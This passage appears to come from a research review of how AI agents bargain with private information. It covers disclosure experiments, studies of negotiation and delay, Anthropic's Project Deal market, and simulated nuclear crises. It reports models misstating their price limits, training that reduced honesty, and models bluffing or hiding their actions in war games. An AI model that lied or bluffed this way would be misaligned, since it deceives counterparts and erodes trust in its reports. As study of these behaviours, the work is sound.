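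An agent also has to know that it is inside the secure hardware, and a language model can judge this only from the text it receives. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question, and another model scored how much of the invention the answer revealed. Some agents could call a tool that reported whether the hardware had passed a security check. All 2,000 runs used ordinary machines and simulated checks.

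| Evidence given to the inventor's agent | Mean disclosure (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Statement that the hardware is not secure | 0.303 |
| Statement that the hardware is secure | 0.445 |
| Same statement, and the check passes | 0.468 |
| Same statement, but the check fails | 0.091 |

The bare statement, which anyone could have typed, raised disclosure by 0.142 on average, and a successful check added only 0.023 more. The effect of the check varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.237 to 0.640 when the check passed, while GPT-4o disclosed 71% less. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park found that models that were offered confidential negotiations formed fewer and weaker alliances. Secure hardware may therefore achieve little until models respond sensibly to proof that it is secure.

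Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need for a sealed room, but the other side has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and later discovers that it is an elephant, not a forklift. Proof that something is possible can also be valuable in itself. They note that during the Second World War, learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had succeeded would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

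### Proving a willingness to fight

Resolve is harder to prove than identity or data. The nearest technical result may be in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for proving properties of a network without revealing its weights. The system can prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, the proof takes five minutes to produce and ten seconds to check. In principle, a proof of the same form could show that a small bargaining network rejects every offer in some range, which would come close to proving its reservation value. But large language models have billions of parameters, and A would still need to know that the network in the proof made B's decisions.

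An agent might instead promise to pay if its claim proves false. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies promises like a shopkeeper's offer to refund a defective product. In the first section's example, an unresolved B gains 0.3 by passing for resolved, so a forfeit larger than that would remove its incentive to lie. However, Geffner's model assumes that the truth becomes known afterwards. If A believes B and makes the lower demand, there is no war, and A may never learn whether B would have fought. Payments are better suited to claims about data that someone can check later, such as the size of an army.

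Clifton gives three reasons why even capable AI systems might fail to disclose what they know. First, opaque systems might be able to design more transparent successors, but if the work is slow, a system that does it could fall dangerously behind its rivals. Developers who build opaque systems early may therefore make the problem hard to fix later. Second, AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves or scrutinise one another. Third, a complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that the only way to discover it would be to run computationally demanding simulations of what the civilisation would do.

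Partial progress in verification may bring no benefit at first. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, simulated eight simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma with incomplete information about each other's code. In one set of runs, a program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent it should cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it.

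Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage threats. Better verification can also do harm if only some systems can prove what they disclose, as a variation on the first section's example shows. Suppose the chance that B is unresolved is 40% instead of 70%. A then makes the safe demand of 0.6 and there is no war. Now suppose half of all Bs, resolved or not, can prove their costs, and A rewards resolved Bs slightly for doing so. The Bs that stay silent are now more likely than not to be unresolved (40 out of every 70), so A demands 0.9 from them. The resolved Bs that can't prove their costs fight, so war occurs 30% of the time. In this example, war begins once more than a third of Bs can prove their costs, and it disappears only when all of them can.

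## Experiments on language models that bargain with private information

Language models may not bargain like the perfectly calculating agents of game theory. Experiments can test this because researchers know each side's true reservation value and can compare it with what that side claims. Neural networks were negotiating in natural language by 2017, when Mike Lewis and colleagues published *Deal or No Deal?*. Three studies from 2026 examine how private information affects such negotiations.

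### Haggling over groceries

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over cheap groceries such as rice and canned tuna. The buyer and seller each had a reservation price, and they had up to six rounds to agree. In each round, both simultaneously named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint of their prices once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

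Each agent knew its own reservation price. The researchers varied whether both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither also knew the other's. An agent that did not know the other's price knew the range it came from. Each of five models played 80 negotiations under each of the four conditions, for a total of 320 per model.

Agents reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every condition, but the design made agreement easy. The rice seller's reservation price was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so both would accept $2.10 whatever their exact values. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that some worthwhile trades must fail applies only when the two ranges overlap. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models divide the gains from a trade than of whether private information prevents deals.

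GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, read the transcripts and rated how honest each informed agent was about its price. A score of 0 meant an outright lie, 1 a misleading claim, 2 withholding damaging information without misleading anyone, and 4 helping the other side even at the agent's own expense. The table gives these scores alongside the uninformed side's share of the surplus (the gap between the two reservation prices).

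| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Informed seller's honesty | Uninformed seller's share | Informed buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 1.09 | 68% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 1.04 | 64% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 1.20 | 62% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 1.13 | 67% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 1.25 | 64% | 1.23 |

Informed agents misled their opponents but still got the smaller share, although bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that informed agents made concessions towards the other side's ambitious opening price, while their own false claims were not convincing enough to move the other side. The prediction also assumes that the informed side can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer or hold out strategically, and this game had no final-offer stage. However, preliminary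 trials with alternating offers gave similar results.

A lie could still get a model a better deal in individual cases. In one negotiation where each side knew only its own price limit, Claude Opus 4.7 was willing to sell a loaf of bread for $1.32 but said that it could not go below $2.30. The buyer, who would have paid up to $2.64, agreed to $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the surplus. But because each model bargained only against itself, the averages cannot show whether a dishonest model would do better than an honest one.

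The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own share of the surplus and giving it nothing when talks failed. In the same condition used for training, the trained buyer pushed prices down by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. The trained seller pushed prices up by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. The more aggressive seller charged so much that the untrained buyer lost money on average, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell by 28 percentage points.

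Training one model in both roles against itself moved prices in the seller's favour rather than to an even split, and more negotiations failed. In one condition, the share of the available surplus that the two sides realised together fell from 90% to 83%. The trade-off between a better price and a greater risk of no deal resembles A's gamble on a high demand in Fearon's game.

Some of the measured fall in honesty may reflect harder demands rather than more lies. In a negotiation over salt, the seller opened with almost the same bland message before and after this joint training. But its first price rose from $5.50 to $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17, and its honesty score dropped from 2 to 0. The training results also come from a single model with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

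### What happens when both sides know more

If private information causes bargaining to fail, giving each side the other's information should help. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, mostly pairing each with copies of itself. In their bargaining game, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value took turns proposing prices, with a limit of two, four or six messages. With the least disclosure, each agent knew only its own figure and the range of possible values. Under coarse disclosure, the agents also knew whether a profitable deal existed, and under full disclosure, both knew both figures.

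With four messages, GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal 70% of the time under coarse disclosure and 93.3% of the time under full disclosure. But the deals were more lopsided under full disclosure. The average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where an even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84, and a 94–6 split scores about 0.23.

With only two messages, the bargaining is almost Fearon's game, since one side makes a demand and the other accepts or refuses. If the side making the demand knows the other's reservation value, it should demand nearly all the gains, as GPT-5.1 did. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains on average when they moved first and 0.4% when the buyer moved first. Longer talks made deals more even for several models. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six.

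Whether an information advantage helped also depended on who moved first. In two-message games, the researchers compared coarse disclosure with a version in which only the seller knew both figures. Sellers gained from this advantage in all ten models when they moved first, but did no better in nine of the ten when the buyer moved first. An agent that can only accept or refuse has little use for knowing the other side's limit, so the poor results of informed agents in the grocery experiment may be partly due to the rules of the game.

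One transcript is a small example of Fearon's mechanism. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25, and the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had noted a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer concluded that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller refused again, and they ran out of messages without reaching a deal that would have benefited both. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example does not prove that the seller intended to deceive or that its false claim changed the buyer's behaviour.

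In two other settings, full disclosure often reduced the total gains. In the trading game, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. With coarse disclosure, each agent learned how the other ranked the goods, and with full disclosure it also learned the exact values. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without discussion. With coarse disclosure, they learned how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, and with full disclosure they learned the exact values and costs.

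| Setting | Model | Share of possible gains, coarse disclosure | Share of possible gains, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade, ten goods | GPT-5.1 | 63.8% | 80.4% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

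Knowing exact values helps agents find good trades, especially when many exchanges are possible, but it also helps each agent claim a larger share. In markets where the second agent had more room to do this, full disclosure raised the second GPT-6 Sol agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and cut the first agent's by 22.5.

In the auctions, full disclosure led sellers to ask for more in every model and buyers to offer less in all but one. Many bids therefore fell short of the asking prices even though both sides would have gained from trading. Private information cannot explain these missed trades, because none remained. They look more like the miscoordination over incompatible demands that Clifton and colleagues added to Fearon's causes of conflict.

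A mediator could use the exact values without this problem. The researchers ran a version of the trading game with four models, in which a third copy of the model proposed the trade it thought would produce the largest total gain and the two agents privately accepted or refused. Agents negotiating directly did better with coarse than with full disclosure, while the mediator did best with full disclosure and came close to the maximum. When the mediator had less information, direct negotiation worked better because the two agents could learn from each other's offers. The researchers gave the mediator the true values, so it did not depend on honest reports as the mediator in the revelation principle does.

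Throughout the study, the researchers decided what each agent learned about the other, and the information the researchers disclosed was always true. In the trading and bargaining games, agents could volunteer more information but could not prove it. No agent chose between offering proof and staying silent, so the study does not test unraveling or conditional disclosure.

### Delay as a cost of private information

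Private information can also waste value even when the two sides eventually agree. A buyer who expects weak demand for a product cannot prove it by saying so, because a buyer who expects strong demand would say the same to get a lower price. But refusing an offer and waiting costs the buyer who expects strong demand more, since that buyer has more profit to lose, so a refusal is evidence of weak demand. Similarly, a small nation can show that it is hard to subdue by fighting a losing war. In both cases, the two sides would have done better to accept the final terms at the start.

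Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured the cost of delay in a supply-chain game. The buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, while the seller considers each equally likely. The buyer and seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each extra round multiplies a side's profit by its discount factor, which ranges from 0.4 for an impatient side to 0.9 for a patient one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 in the first round falls to 81 by the third.

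The study compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with perfectly rational players. If the buyer moves first, rational players agree at once, because the offer reveals the buyer's type. If the seller moves first, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. A low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Rational players therefore take 1.25 rounds on average and lose less than 4% of the surplus to delay.

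The full study covers 9,840 negotiations. In the main set of 2,160, where each model bargained against a copy of itself, agents agreed 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average. The delay destroyed 21% of the surplus when both sides were patient and 34% when the buyer was very impatient.

Not all of this delay is due to private information. Sellers who moved first proposed about 60 units on average, midway between what the two types of buyer would want, instead of making an offer designed to reveal which type they faced. The more capable models also took longer than the weakest ones (3.25 rounds versus 2.75) but found better contracts. The study did not test sellers who knew the demand, so its results cannot separate the delay caused by the buyer's private information from ordinary haggling.

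Some evidence suggests that buyers misrepresented their type. The researchers coded the agents' reasoning and found that high-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand ones in about 14% of their turns, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand ones in about 1%. Yet buyers imitated the other type least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts the most imitation.

Free-form messages made little difference. When agents could exchange only numerical offers, the agreement rate fell to 96.4% and negotiations lengthened slightly, to 3.15 rounds. This is roughly what one would expect of cheap talk, although the messages may also have helped agents explain complicated offers.

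The losses from delay come partly from the scoring, since a round between language models takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discount factors as a stress test of bargaining when delay causes large losses.

### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to showing such agents in real use. In December 2025, the company had Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then traded on their behalf for a week without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

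Each agent had private instructions about its owner's prices. Anthropic reports what people paid and how satisfied they were, but not how often agents misstated their limits. At least one agent revealed its budget when it advertised for a bicycle, saying it had up to $100 to spend. It then bought one for $65 from a seller who had first asked for $75.

In parallel markets where the deals were not carried out, a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, bargained for some employees in place of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a noticeable difference given the median price of $12. Employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

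### Simulated nuclear crises

In all of these markets, an agent that failed to reach a deal was no worse off than before, and it could not threaten to do harm. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied bargaining under threat by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention, so comparing them gives a direct measure of bluffing and concealment.

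When Claude chose mild actions, its announcements matched them 84% of the time. When it chose actions in the middle of the scale, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time and bluffed 3% of the time. This is closer to Fearon's examples of states that hide their plans than to his formal model, in which weak sides pretend to be resolved. But sorting turns by the action chosen produces some of this pattern, because an aggressive action leaves less room for an even more aggressive announcement.

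In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 bluffed on turn 18, announcing nuclear escalation but carrying out only conventional operations. On the next turn, it announced a nuclear campaign and carried it out. Gemini, which had to choose its own action at the same time, predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2's threats had so often been empty. A random accident in the simulation then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

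These accidents also created private information about resolve. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was unintended. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and it planned to exploit this.

Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear threats or strikes, and no model ever chose even a minimal concession. The few successes came from sides that had carried out earlier threats, which fits Fearon's view that it takes costly actions, rather than cheap talk, to persuade an opponent. Payne also concludes, on weak evidence, that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict. The evidence comes largely from one game, in which two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also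 found each other highly credible, but their game lasted 40 turns.

The models' aggression may partly reflect their instructions. The simulation gave the leaders personalities, including an unpredictable one, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. Every game also ended with a winner, so the games were more like contests than negotiations over a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. The models also don't suffer the consequences of starting a simulated nuclear war.

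Gemini's mistake on the final turn was more than a failure to notice the danger. In another game against GPT-5.2, it warned that repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted restraint. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) found a similar gap between judgement and action in repeated negotiations among five parties. Each party had a private minimum it would accept, and one secretly wanted the talks to fail. The others scored how much they trusted each party and identified the saboteur within a few games. The scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement, but also telling these parties how to use them raised it by up to 23 percentage points.
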